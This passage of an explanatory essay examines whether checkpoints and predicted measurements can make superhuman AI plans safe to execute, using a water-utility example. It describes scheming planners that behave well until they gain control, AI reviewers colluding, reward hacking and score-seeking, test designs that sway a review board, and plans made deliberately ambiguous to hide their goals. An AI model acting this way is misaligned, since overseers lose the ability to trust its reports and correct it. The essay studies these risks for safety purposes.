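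One commenter replied that reviewers don't have to accept every program they are given. If they can't tell whether a program stops, they can return it and ask for one that obviously does, just as someone who can't tell whether a pile of sand is over six inches tall can ask for a taller pile. The board could likewise return any plan it can't understand, as Drexler recommends.

This is risky if the planner keeps supplying bad plans. Suppose the board independently catches each bad plan with a probability of 90%. If it receives ten in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is

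1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar objection to having AI solve the alignment problem. They argue that developers can keep asking for new ideas until they get one too complicated for them to find its flaws, but the flaws will still be there. Noticing that an AI system proposes bad plans also doesn't enable developers to make it propose good ones.

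The commenter who defended returning unclear work also argued that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points it out, and that other AI systems could point it out. The commenter cited a contest for innocent-looking code with hidden malicious behaviour, where laypeople could fairly easily recognise the attacks they had looked at once somebody explained them. Another reader objected that finding and fixing one flaw after another never shows that none remain. A third suggested that checking whether some actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be harder than any problem in NP. There is usually nothing a reviewer could point to that would show a plan has no flaws.

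Wentworth makes a practical argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He writes that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers miss these flaws because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI.

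This is a serious problem when choosing observables. Somebody has to understand how the treatment could fail to decide that lead at the tap matters and the thickness of the crust doesn't, which is much the same knowledge the board lacked when it tried to judge the plan. Without a proof like the one in STRIPS, the board has only the planner's suggestions and whatever other cities measure, and those cities may not have used this treatment. Most of the difficulty was in deciding to measure lead, since comparing a reading of 5 with a range of 3 to 6 is easy.

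The board may also learn little from a failed reading about what caused it. A comment under the 2024 essay describes an expensive product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. When the product fails, the worker who made one small connector can't tell, even afterwards, whether the connector was at fault. The board would have a similar problem with a reading of 7.

Some readers thought Wentworth held ordinary purchases to too high a standard. One said that looking into popular products had mostly revealed clever features, and that software passing its tests without doing anything strange was significant evidence in its favour. According to a reply, Wentworth's claim is testable, but testing it would require in-depth research into many products. Wentworth sees almost no chance that Christiano is basically right that checking is generally easy, but a significant chance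 that people will successfully outsource most alignment work to AI.

### Carlsmith on which work people can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that some types of work are harder to evaluate than others. The easiest is work whose only aim is to improve a single number. Next comes what he calls normal science, such as biology, where people can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. The hardest is conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the long-term future, where people can do little except think about it and have a worse record of reaching agreement. He classifies research as conceptual by how people can evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking produced it.

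On that view, the rule could turn part of an incomprehensible plan into something like normal science, because the plan would include a prediction of lead levels in week 4. Its claims about year ten would remain closer to speculation.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Other AI systems can help people judge outputs, though he doubts that this would enable typical online gig workers to evaluate new research in string theory. To judge the process, people can study how an AI system behaves on tasks they can check and try to establish whether it behaves the same way on tasks they can't. A planner's record at earlier checkpoints is evidence of this kind. Carlsmith expects these methods to improve because businesses that want to automate other sciences also need them. He thinks "we have a real shot" at automating alignment research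 safely.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried, even about AI systems that aren't trying to sabotage the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, because human judgement is systematically flawed on tasks without clear criteria. It adds that pieces of evidence may be wrong together, because they share assumptions and methods and come from AI agents with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). If the water board's planner, its critic and the program that interprets the laboratory results are all copies of one model, all three could overlook the crust, so their agreement is worth little more than a single opinion.

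### Good behaviour until the step that matters

A planner could also intend harm. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky expects that an AI system with aims its developers didn't want would give no sign of those aims until it was almost certain to win.

Suppose that the last row of the water plan gives the planner direct control of the city's valves, and that it wanted this from the beginning. It then has every reason to get the lead right in the earlier rows. In the earlier illustration, four hits were strong evidence that the planner understood the pipes. Now compare an honest planner with a dishonest one that understands the pipes just as well. Each hits the range 90% of the time, so four hits multiply the odds of honesty by

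(0.9 / 0.9)⁴ = 1

The board has learned that the planner is competent but nothing about what it wants.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that events expose a system's false beliefs, because these lead to false predictions, but don't expose bad goals that happen to produce good behaviour in every case people have tested. Testing beforehand is also difficult because a system has a real chance to overpower its operators only once it can expect to succeed. Researchers can imitate that situation, but he expects any good behaviour they train into the system there to break down in the real one.

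Yudkowsky also does not think a second AI system would solve the problem. Even if the two systems had different aims, the checker could approve the other's design in return for a share of the gains. They would need to verify each other's commitments, which he thinks sufficiently advanced systems could do. If so, Drexler's competing planners would be much less useful for catching deception, though they could still expose honest mistakes.

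Carlsmith calls this kind of hidden power-seeking *scheming*, and agrees that it would require higher standards of evaluation. He adds that a schemer might withhold good work it could do. Even a careful reading of the water plan would not reveal that the planner had a better treatment in mind. He sees three ways forward: scheming might not arise by default in the systems people want to use, people might detect or prevent it, or they might get safe, expert-level work out of schemers anyway. He finds the last option "quite scary" and thinks it would probably require strong methods for judging outputs. Checkpoints could contribute to those methods, but they do little to show whether a planner is scheming.

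The board has one defence that doesn't depend on understanding the planner's aims, which is to ask how much harm a hostile planner could do at each step. Control of the valves would let it do a lot of harm regardless of the chemistry, so the board could refuse that step. This only works if the dangerous step looks dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks a much smarter system could do harm just by producing text that people read, in which case it wouldn't need control of the valves. His objection is much weaker if the planner is only somewhat better than the city's chemists.

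### Four questions that divide the two sides

A water board can't settle how capable future planners will be or what they will want. But the two sides also disagree about four narrower questions, which are easier to investigate:

1. **Do matching measurements show that a plan is on a safe course?** Supporters count each successful forecast as evidence for the plan. Sceptics think it may show only that the planner can forecast that measurement.
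2. **Can someone other than the planner choose the observables well?** The planner may know best what could go wrong, but it could also pick measurements that are easy to game. Outsiders may not know what to look for.
3. **Can a stop come in time?** The board's case for starting small assumes that trouble will show up while the utility can still reverse the change, and that reversing it will work.
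4. **Do reviewers act on a bad reading?** Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which automated research continues by default and people intervene only if they identify a problem. They would have to notice the problem, and then be willing to stop work that may have been going well for months.

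## Whether matching observations show that a plan is on a safe course

A planner can choose its observables in good faith and still be wrong about whether its plan is safe. Even if nobody has tampered with the samples and every reading so far has fallen inside the predicted range, the new treatment may be dissolving the crust inside the city's pipes, because the planner's model leaves out the crust or misjudges how fast it thins. How much the readings should reassure the board depends on how often a plan that was going wrong would have produced the same ones.

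### What a correct prediction is worth

In the supporters' illustration, four successful forecasts multiplied the odds that the planner understood the pipes by 81. The board cares more about whether the plan is safe, and on that question the same readings may count for much less. Suppose a safe plan would meet each prediction 98% of the time and a dangerous one 95% of the time. These figures are invented, but the gap could easily be this small if the danger takes years to reach the taps, since both plans would produce ordinary water until then. Ten independent successes multiply the odds that the plan is safe by

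(0.98 / 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 1.36

A board that started at even odds would end up about 58% confident. With a checkpoint every four weeks, that takes 40 weeks.

A stronger observable would be one for which a safe plan still meets the prediction 98% of the time, but a dangerous plan only 20% of the time. A single success would multiply the odds that the plan is safe by 4.9, raising the board's confidence from 50% to about 83%. The weaker observable would need 52 successes, or four years of checkpoints, to do the same.

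The two observables look equally good because a safe plan meets either prediction 98% of the time. They differ only in how often a dangerous plan would also meet the prediction, which determines how well each observable distinguishes safe plans from dangerous ones and therefore how useful it is. The water plan's row has no column for this rate.

A failed prediction is stronger evidence than a successful one. With the weak observable, a safe plan misses its prediction at 2% of checkpoints and a dangerous plan at 5%, so one miss offsets the evidence from about 29 successes. But over ten checkpoints, a board that stopped at the first miss would halt only 40% of dangerous plans, and it would also halt 18% of safe ones.

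All of this assumes that the readings are independent. If the ten successes all come from the same kind of pipe, they may provide no more evidence than one success, which would leave the board 51% confident after 40 weeks.

To judge from matching observations whether a plan is on a safe course, someone has to know what observations a dangerous plan would produce. Engineers can sometimes calculate these from equations.

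### When no series of readings can reveal the damage

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, has an exact test for whether measurements can reveal a hidden state. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) covers systems whose variables affect one another in proportions that are fixed or change over time. Such a system is *completely observable* if, however it is described, every variable affects the measurements, either directly or through other variables.

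The water plan reduces to two variables. Let *x*₁ be the excess lead at the taps, in parts per billion above what the plan predicts, and *x*₂ the damage to the crust. Each week,

*x*₁(*t*+1) = *x*₁(*t*) + *a*·*x*₂(*t*)

*x*₂(*t*+1) = 1.1·*x*₂(*t*)

The damage grows by 10% a week, and each unit of damage adds an amount *a* of lead to the water. The utility measures only *x*₁. To apply the test, we write down how much this week's value of each variable contributes to each reading.

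| | *x*₁ this week | *x*₂ this week |
|---|---|---|
| This week's reading | 1 | 0 |
| Next week's reading | 1 | *a* |

The *rank* of this table is the number of rows that provide something the other rows don't. If the rank equals the number of variables, which is two here, the readings can reveal both. With two variables, two rows are enough, because readings from later weeks only repeat combinations of these. (Kalman worked in continuous time, but the test has the same form for weekly steps.)

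If *a* is 0, the rows are identical and the rank is one, so the taps would give the same readings whether the damage was 1 or 1,000. Sampling more taps, using a better laboratory or collecting ten more years of data wouldn't help. Kalman notes that observability doesn't depend on a system's inputs, so varying the dose of the chemical wouldn't reveal the damage either.

If *a* stays at 0, the damage never puts lead in anyone's water. The worrying case is a crust that holds its lead until it thins past a certain point and then breaks off. Until that week, *a* is 0, every prediction comes true, and the readings contain no sign of the coming break.

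If *a* is 0.1, the rank is two and the damage is observable. If the readings were perfect, the board could calculate the damage exactly by subtracting this week's reading from next week's and dividing by 0.1. But real readings are each off by about 1, so the difference is off by about 1.4, and dividing by 0.1 increases the error to about 14. The estimate is therefore useless if the true damage is 1.

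So the board has to wait for the lead to build up. If the damage starts at 1 and there is no excess lead at first, the excess after *t* weeks is 1.1ᵗ − 1. It is 0.46 in week 4 and 1.14 in week 8, both too small to tell from noise. It first passes 2, or twice the noise, in week 12. If the planner had expected a reading of 4, the tap readings also first leave the predicted range of 3 to 6 that week. By then the damage has more than tripled and may be irreversible.

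Kalman's main result is that a record of inputs and outputs identifies only the part of a system that the inputs can influence and the outputs can reveal. His simplest example is a circuit with an inductor and a capacitor, whose values are chosen so that the circuit draws the same current as a plain resistor if it starts with no stored charge or magnetic flux. Whatever voltage someone then applies at the terminals, the current never shows how much charge and flux have built up inside.

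Engineers had been making this mistake. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, complained of "numerous inaccurate stability analyses" in the recent literature. He traced them to a standard mathematical description of how inputs affect outputs, which describes a linear system fully only if the system is controllable and observable. Engineers could have the right equations for everything they measured and still wrongly conclude that a system was stable.

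The board can settle for a weaker requirement, which control theorists call *detectability*. A system is detectable if every part that the measurements can't reveal dies away by itself. If the crust healed by 10% a week, the utility could safely ignore it. If it doesn't heal, the utility can cut out a few lengths of pipe and measure the crust directly, which adds a row to the table and makes the rank two even when *a* is 0. A dangerous plan might well pass a check on crust thickness only 20% of the time.

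But the rank test is only useful to somebody who has already thought of the crust and put *x*₂ in the equations.

### Faults that must show up within a fixed time

The quantities in the water example change gradually, but plans also depend on discrete events that nobody may see, such as a valve sticking. Meera Sampath and colleagues defined *diagnosability* for systems with such events in a 1995 paper, and *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) builds on that paper. A fault is diagnosable if, within a fixed number of steps after it occurs, every possible continuation produces observations that no fault-free run could have produced. To prove that a fault isn't diagnosable, it is enough to find two runs, one with the fault and one without, that look the same however long you watch.

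Diagnosability is a much stricter standard than the one in the probability calculation. Suppose a crumbling crust makes the water cloudy nine times out of ten, and the water is otherwise almost never cloudy. Clear water would then be good evidence that the crust is intact. But the fault still wouldn't be diagnosable from cloudiness, because the water stays clear in one out of ten cases where the crust crumbles.

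The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) distinguish between detecting a fault immediately, detecting it eventually and detecting it within a fixed number of steps. In one example, a faulty system can keep producing the normal signal for any number of steps before it switches permanently to a different one. An observer who keeps watching will always detect the fault eventually, but no fixed number of steps is guaranteed to be enough.

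The water plan has the same problem even when *a* is 0.1. If the damage starts at 0.01 instead of 1, the excess lead doesn't pass 2 until week 56, and if it starts at 0.0001, not until week 104. Any damage eventually shows up, but no checkpoint is late enough to catch all of it. A clean reading in week 12 rules out damage that began at 1 or more in the first week, but not damage that began smaller or later. To set a useful date, the planner has to specify the smallest fault that matters and how fast it could grow.

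In *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, one alarm reports the failure of a power supply with a backup battery. The alarm's deadline depends on the battery's capacity, which determines how soon operators need to know about the failure.

How people run a system also affects whether its faults are diagnosable. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, observed that engineers often designed the controller and the diagnostic equipment separately, which could make faults harder to detect, and proposed designing them together. A planner could do something similar by having the utility switch the district with the oldest pipes first, because damage would probably show soonest there. The proposed rule wouldn't require this, because a planner could comply by finishing its plan and then looking for things to measure.

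### When a passed check does prove safety

Some monitors provide much more than evidence of safety. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) start by asking what it implies about safety when a monitor's conditions are met. They study machines whose physical movement is controlled by software, such as cars, trains and aircraft.

They first argue that checking the safety condition itself is often useless. If a car must stay at least a foot from other cars, an alarm at one foot may come too late to prevent a crash. A useful monitor checks that the car still has room to stop, which depends on its speed and the physics of braking. The water board's limit on lead has the same weakness if the crust can fail faster than the utility can respond.

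To build such a monitor, engineers first write a model that includes the control software, the physics and the possible sensor error, and prove that every run of the model is safe. From the same model, they derive a formula that a computer can evaluate on each new reading. The formula checks whether the model allows the change between the last two readings, given the possible sensor error. If the model allows a quantity only to grow, for example, a reading of 2 followed by 3 fits, but with exact sensors 3 followed by 2 doesn't. As long as the readings fit, the safety proof applies to the real machine. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over.

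A passed check then entails safety, which the board could not conclude from any number of successful forecasts. This holds only if the model contains everything that bears on safety, the sensors are never off by more than a stated amount, and the controller leaves enough margin for every true value the readings allow. The monitor tests the model continually, but only on the variables the model contains. If the water model left out the crust, a monitor derived from it could show no problem until the crust broke.

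Mitsch and Platzer also show that a sound check can miss slow change. In their example, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, which should be constant at 0.5, with a sensor that can be off by 0.1. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one has to tolerate a difference of 0.2, because the two errors might be in opposite directions. The true speed can therefore drift for several steps without triggering an alarm. By their formula, the total deviation could reach 2.2 after ten steps, more than four times the expected speed. They catch this drift with a monitor that carries forward bounds based on all the readings so far.

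The same choice makes a large difference to the water plan. The table is based on weekly readings, *a* = 0.1, initial damage of 1 and independent noise of 1 in each reading. An alarm occurs when the deviation reaches twice the noise.

| How the board judges the readings | Week of the alarm | Excess lead by then (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All readings together, looking for 10% growth | 9 | 1.4 |
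| Each reading against the original prediction | 12 | 2.1 |
| Each reading against the previous week's | 33 | 22 |

A planner that honestly updates its forecasts with each new reading may unintentionally put the board in the situation described in the last row, because each new range would start from the latest reading and the next reading would fall inside it. Planners should revise their forecasts when they learn something, but the board would do well to keep the original ranges and compare every later reading with those too.

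### Monitors learned from data

Proofs need a model, and engineers often can't write one that is accurate enough. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) have a computer learn much of the model from simulated runs. In one example, an aircraft is coming in to land while vehicles cross the runway. The aircraft can't observe the vehicles' true positions, so the monitor has to estimate the risk of a collision from what the aircraft's sensors report.

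The model lists the possible states and the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. Because these probabilities come from limited data, each is stored as a range. The ranges start very wide and shrink as more runs are added, and the learning algorithm requests extra runs where its risk estimates are still imprecise. When monitoring a real run, the system reports the highest risk the ranges allow, so its estimates are more cautious when it has less data.

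This worked well on small problems. In a test with two robots, a version that stored single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, while the version with ranges almost always overestimated it. Methods that learned from past observations, without a model of the states, were much less accurate.

Skurka and colleagues define an ideal monitor as one that makes the best possible use of what it can observe. It does roughly what the board did with its odds, but with every state and probability specified. They point out that even this monitor can misjudge a risk, because different hidden events can produce the same observations.

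A city would find it hard to supply what the learner needs. The researchers gave it the list of states and used background knowledge, such as Newtonian physics, to work out which moves between them were possible. When they withheld some of the variables, the monitor was no longer guaranteed to approach the ideal one, and in a test based on snakes and ladders it sometimes underestimated the risk. On their largest problems, with more than 10,000 states, every method's results were far from ideal. The researchers could also run their simulations as often as they liked, including runs that ended in a collision, but a city can't do this with its only set of pipes.

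### Why social and economic plans lack such a model

Water chemistry is a fairly favourable case, because people understand a good deal about how lead dissolves and can test old pipes in a laboratory. By contrast, an AI system might advise the same city to guarantee bank loans to small firms. Each quarter, the council would measure the share of firms that miss payments, which the AI system predicts will be between 1% and 3%.

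Few firms will default if the plan is going well, but few may default at first even if banks are lending to hopeless firms, because those firms can repay old loans with new ones. Defaults correspond to *x*₁ and the stock of bad debt to *x*₂, with *a* close to 0 until the lending stops. The low default counts that the council recorded as successes would be of the 98-to-95 kind.

An economist who thought of this could suggest measuring how many firms borrow to repay earlier loans. But the council would not have the complete list of variables it needs to run a rank test. People know to look for bad debt because they have seen it in past lending booms. The plan might instead fail through a change in who starts firms, in how much rival towns resent the subsidy, or in something nobody has a name for.

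*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty for self-driving cars and robots. Improving the probabilities a system assigns to the futures it represents won't reveal a hazard that its model leaves out. If the model doesn't include a pedestrian behind the parked van, adjusting the other probabilities won't add one. People at least agree on the main kinds of object found in streets, but there is no comparable list for an economic plan.

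They also stress that actions change how others behave. Other drivers respond differently to a car that edges into a junction than to one that waits, and records of past driving show only what followed the choices drivers actually made. The loan guarantee would similarly change how banks lend, since they have less reason to turn down weak firms once the city covers the losses. Any relation between defaults and bad debt that the planner learned from earlier years would then be out of date because of the plan itself.

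Kalman showed that if a system's equations change over time, the same record of inputs and outputs can fit both a system that settles down and one that runs out of control. His theorem concerns linear systems with known mathematics, so it doesn't apply directly to a city's economy. It does suggest that long agreement between forecasts and readings is weaker evidence that a plan is safe where the rules keep shifting.

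Harm can also build up from steps that each look acceptable. Ma and colleagues give the example of a slightly pushy merge that causes no collision but sets off a chain of sudden braking further back. In a plan with twenty quarterly checkpoints, every reading could be within range while the total effect was one the council would have refused at the start. A checkpoint for the cumulative effect would help, but only if someone knew which effects to add up.

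If many other cities had guaranteed loans, the council could roughly estimate its odds without a model by counting how many of the programmes that ended badly had low defaults in the first year. If 19 out of 20 did, the 95% figure would be based on evidence. This is probably the best available substitute for equations, and it suits ordinary plans by ordinary planners. But a superhuman planner is most useful when it proposes something nobody has tried, and in that case there are no earlier failures to count.

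The supporters' argument is strongest where engineers can write down how the system works, and there a well-chosen check can be backed by a proof. For an open-ended plan, successful forecasts mainly rule out failures that someone has thought of and that would have appeared by now. That is still useful, because plans often fail early and in familiar ways.

The reviewers could ask for another column in the plan giving, for each way the planner thinks the plan could fail, the probability that the reading would stay within range anyway. An honest planner would often have to write 95%, and the board would then know that a good result in week 4 is weak evidence that the plan is safe. But a planner that preferred weak observables could understate the probability, for example by writing 20%.

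## How a planner could game observables it chooses itself

If the planner writes 20% in that column when the true figure is 95%, the board has no easy way to find out. The planner also chose the observable, the range, the date and the abort condition. It can use any of these choices to make the plan easier to pass without making it safer, usually without writing anything false.

### Six ways a plan's own checks can mislead

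All six could also happen by accident or for a legitimate reason, so the board should ask about them whether or not it trusts the planner.

The simplest way to game an observable is to choose one that would look good even if the plan were failing. For example, the planner might propose measuring the new chemical's concentration in the water as it leaves the treatment works. The utility controls the dose, so the reading will almost certainly be within range even if the crust in the pipes is dissolving a mile away. The board should ask whether the reading would change if the plan were failing, because one that would stay the same shows only that the pumps work.

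A good observable is still useless if its predicted range is too wide. Suppose the 90th percentile for lead in this city has stayed between 2 and 12 parts per billion for ten years, and the planner predicts 1 to 14. Every reading from the old treatment would have counted as a success for the new one. The board can check for this by counting the past readings in its records that fall outside the predicted range.

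The date of each check matters too. If a plan tests children's blood for lead in month 12, the children will have drunk the water for a year before the results can reveal a problem. That check might still look like the most responsible one in the plan, because lead in children's blood is much closer to what the board cares about than lead at the tap. For each check, the board needs to know what harm a failing plan would already have done to people by the date of the reading.

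Some steps in a plan change the readings directly. Suppose the utility hands out tap filters, starting with the households that volunteered to have their water tested. The filters protect those families, but they also remove lead before it reaches the sample bottle, so the week-4 result would be low even if the new treatment had made the water worse. A reviewer can catch this problem by asking whether any other step in the plan would improve the reading if the treatment were failing.

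A plan can also seem to offer more evidence than it does. Four rows might cover lead in homes, schools, a hospital and public fountains, all sampled in January. Lead usually dissolves less readily in cold water, so the weather could explain why all four readings are low. As with four readings from one row of modern houses, the board would have little more evidence than a single success would provide. The board could ask the planner to name a single cause that would make all four readings look good while the plan failed.

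Finally, a planner can choose an abort condition that can't occur. "Stop if all 50 taps exceed 8 parts per billion" will never be met if a few of the sampled houses are new and have no lead in their plumbing, even though it sounds strict. Or the condition may be sensible but the abort action harmful. If suddenly returning to the old chemical would loosen what remains of the crust, a board with a bad reading in week 12 would have a good argument for carrying on. So the board should ask beforehand which readings from other cities would have met the condition, and what the water would be like a month after a stop.

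The board can answer some of these questions itself. It has the old readings and can compare dates, and a layperson looking for something like the filters will probably notice them. But judging whether the chemical dose reveals anything about the crust, or whether switching back is safe, requires knowledge of pipe chemistry, so the board would have to ask the planner again. The questions are probably most useful against careless planning. A deceptive planner could still answer them falsely, though its answers would at least be on record for someone to disprove later.

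### Flattering checks without any intent

Training can lead a planner to choose checks that make its plans look good, even if it has no intent to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the system produces many outputs, each output is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Developers might score a planner by whether its plans pass their checkpoints, which seems reasonable but can also reward the planner for setting easy checkpoints.

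Suppose half the plans it writes during training are dangerous. To each plan, the planner attaches either the strong observable from the earlier calculation, which a safe plan passes 98% of the time and a dangerous one 20%, or the weak one, for which the figures are 98% and 95%. Plans with the strong observable pass 59% of the time, and plans with the weak one pass 96.5% of the time. If the planner starts out using both equally often, and each round of training makes them more common in proportion to their pass rates, the ratio of weak to strong after ten rounds is

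(0.965 / 0.59)¹⁰ ≈ 137

The planner needs no idea of what a check is for. It has only repeated what scored well.

Training could also raise the pass rate as the developers intended, by making the plans safer. Making a dangerous plan safe raises its chance of passing by 78 percentage points with the strong observable, but by only 3 with the weak one. Once weak checks are common, training therefore gives little reward for safer plans, and learning about pipe chemistry is much harder than choosing an easy measurement.

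Developers who reward planners for winning reviewers' approval would probably see something similar. A planner that admits a failing plan would pass its check 95% of the time will look worse to most review boards than one that leaves the figure out.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, observed this kind of drift where they could calculate the right answer. They wrote small programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and trained a language model to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered. They trained the model against various flawed scorers and recorded the true score separately.

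One scorer checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, but ignored irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.940 on this check, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its answers with irrelevant features. One late explanation cited eight features, of which three determined the decision. The explanations hadn't become unusually long, so a reader watching for length would have missed the padding. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

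Another scorer rewarded only the correct verdict, "allow" or "block". The model got almost every verdict right from the beginning, so it had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. A planner would likewise learn nothing from a checkpoint that every plan passes.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these results before training. They built pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often each scorer rated the worse one higher. The scorer that ignored padding made this error 21% of the time, and the verdict-only scorer did no better than chance. A scorer that used an AI judge caused no measurable harm. They repeated the padding experiment in ten more training runs, with different models and settings. Each time, the model ended with a lower true score than one trained on the exact score, but the size of the gap varied in ways they couldn't explain.

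These models were small, with about 4 billion parameters, and they wrote explanations, not plans. The equivalent in a plan could be eight rows of measurements, only three of which relate to lead.

More capable models may exploit scores more directly. In *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (2026), a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Mallen, Deeb and Greenblatt conclude that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to exploit flaws in their scoring because doing so increases the score. That is closer to intent, but still doesn't require a hidden plan to harm anyone. Such a planner would favour easy checkpoints because they scored well.

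### How much a planner gains by choosing the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how far someone can influence a decision just by choosing which test the decision-maker sees. Its main example involves a prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of the truth and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and will convict if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but has to report the results honestly. Even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why, the prosecutor can obtain a conviction 60% of the time.

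Suppose the water board thinks a plan has a 30% chance of being safe and will continue it if a checkpoint raises that to at least 50%. Out of 100 such plans, 30 are safe and 70 are dangerous. The board would stop all 100 if the check were uninformative, and would continue only the 30 safe ones if it were perfect. A planner trying to maximize the number of plans that continue would choose a check that all the safe plans pass, along with 30 of the dangerous ones. Half of the 60 plans that pass are then safe, which just meets the board's threshold.

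| Check | Safe plans continued (of 30) | Dangerous plans continued (of 70) | Total continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Planner's best, if the board continues at 50% | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Planner's best, if the board continues at 90% | 30 | 3.3 | 33.3 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the only limit on the planner is that the board's confidence after the check must average out to its confidence before. If the board starts at *p* and continues only when its confidence is at least *t*, the plans it continues contribute at least *t* times their share to that average. Their share therefore can't exceed

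*p* / *t*

as long as *p* is below *t*. This gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% and 0.3 / 0.9 ≈ 33%.

With the same planner, 43% of dangerous plans get through if the board sets a 50% threshold, compared with under 5% at 90%. But the stricter threshold also requires more evidence from an honest planner. One success with the strong observable would raise the board's confidence from 30% to 68%, so the planner would need a second, independent success to pass 90%.

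The planner's best check would look excellent to anyone who investigated the stopped plans. No safe plan ever fails it, so they would find that the board was right to stop every one. All the board's mistakes are among the plans it let continue. With the 50% threshold, the board does no better by following the check than by ignoring the readings and stopping all 100 plans. If it stopped them all, it would make 30 mistakes by stopping safe plans. Following the check leads to the same number of mistakes, because 30 dangerous plans continue, and the board's threshold implies that it considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad.

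Boards that trust the planner at the start do even worse. In this model, a sender benefits from an informative test only if the receiver wouldn't otherwise do what the sender wants. If the board started at 60% confidence and needed only 50% to continue, the planner would have no reason to offer a check that could change the board's mind.

One of the model's main conditions is that the sender commits to a test and can't distort the result, and the proposed rule would provide it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give drug trials as a real example, because companies have to submit the design to regulators before they collect any data. A plan that names its observables before execution makes a similar commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can shade or withhold results never gains more than one who can't, so 60% and 33% are upper limits for other ways of communicating too.

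But these limits hold only if the board knows the check's error rates. In the model, the receiver knows which test the sender chose and how often it gives each result when the defendant is guilty and when he is innocent. Kamenica (2019), in a survey of later research, limits the subject to decision-makers who understand how the information they receive was produced. A board reviewing a superhuman planner may not understand this about the information it receives.

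Suppose the planner offers the weak observable but gives the board the figures for the strong one. The board sees a success, believes that its confidence has risen from 30% to 68%, and continues. This happens for

0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 96%

of plans, and only 31% of those are safe. Raising the threshold to 90% barely helps. The board would ask for two successes, and 92% of plans would supply them, far above the supposed limit of 33%.

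Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, relax a different assumption by letting the two sides start with different beliefs, as a planner and a board do when they disagree about the pipes. A board that starts out too pessimistic about the plan can correct its view as readings come in. But if it misunderstands what the readings mean, more readings of the same kind will make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

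### Plans that control what an observer learns

A planner could also leave the measurements alone and choose its actions so that the measurements reveal little. Researchers have built planners that do this, mainly to protect secrets.

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a robot and an observer who knows what the robot can do but sees only part of what it does. Different actions can produce the same observation. For example, a sensor may show that the robot is holding a block without showing which one. After each observation, the observer can work out every situation that fits the evidence so far. The robot's planner works out the same set of situations and takes it into account.

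The observer has a list of goals the robot might have. If *b* is the set of situations that still seem possible at the end and *G* is the set of candidate goals, a plan is *k-ambiguous* if it achieves the robot's real goal and

|*b* ∩ *G*| ≥ *k*

which means that the observations fit at least *k* goals. It is *j-legible* if they fit at most *j*. A water board would want a plan with *j* equal to 1, so that the readings fit the promised outcome and no other. It would first need a list of the other outcomes, though, and "lead stays low until the crust breaks" would have to be on it.

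Kulkarni and colleagues use the same search program to produce both clear and unclear plans, changing only the condition that ends the search and the estimate that guides it. So a planner that is good at making its plans clear to a particular reviewer already has most of what it needs to make them unclear.

In one demonstration, a robot added sugar to a cup in two different ways. To hide from a person whether it was adding sugar or salt, it asked them to stir something, then took the sugar from an unlabelled container while they were distracted. To make its goal clear, it asked the person to pass the labelled sugar.

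Hiding a goal often takes extra work. In one puzzle with stacked blocks, the ordinary plan took 6 moves and the ambiguous plan took 12, because the robot kept picking up and putting down blocks just to hide its goal. A reviewer could treat such "time-wasting" actions, as Kulkarni and colleagues call them, as a warning. A step that supplied nothing for any later step or for the goal would stand out in the triangle table that STRIPS researchers used to explain their robot's plans. But reviewers who can't follow a plan may not know which steps it needs, and the tap filters have a good purpose. Requiring a legible plan doesn't always work either, as 3 of the 15 block problems then had no solution.

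A plan can be clear to some people and obscure to others. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) covers friendly and hostile observers who watch the same robot. In an example from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), two people watch a delivery truck, and only one has a database that links each package's barcode to the factory it came from. Only that person can tell the truck's goal from its actions. The same readings might similarly alarm the city's chemist and reassure the board, so the board has good reason to ask the chemist about them.

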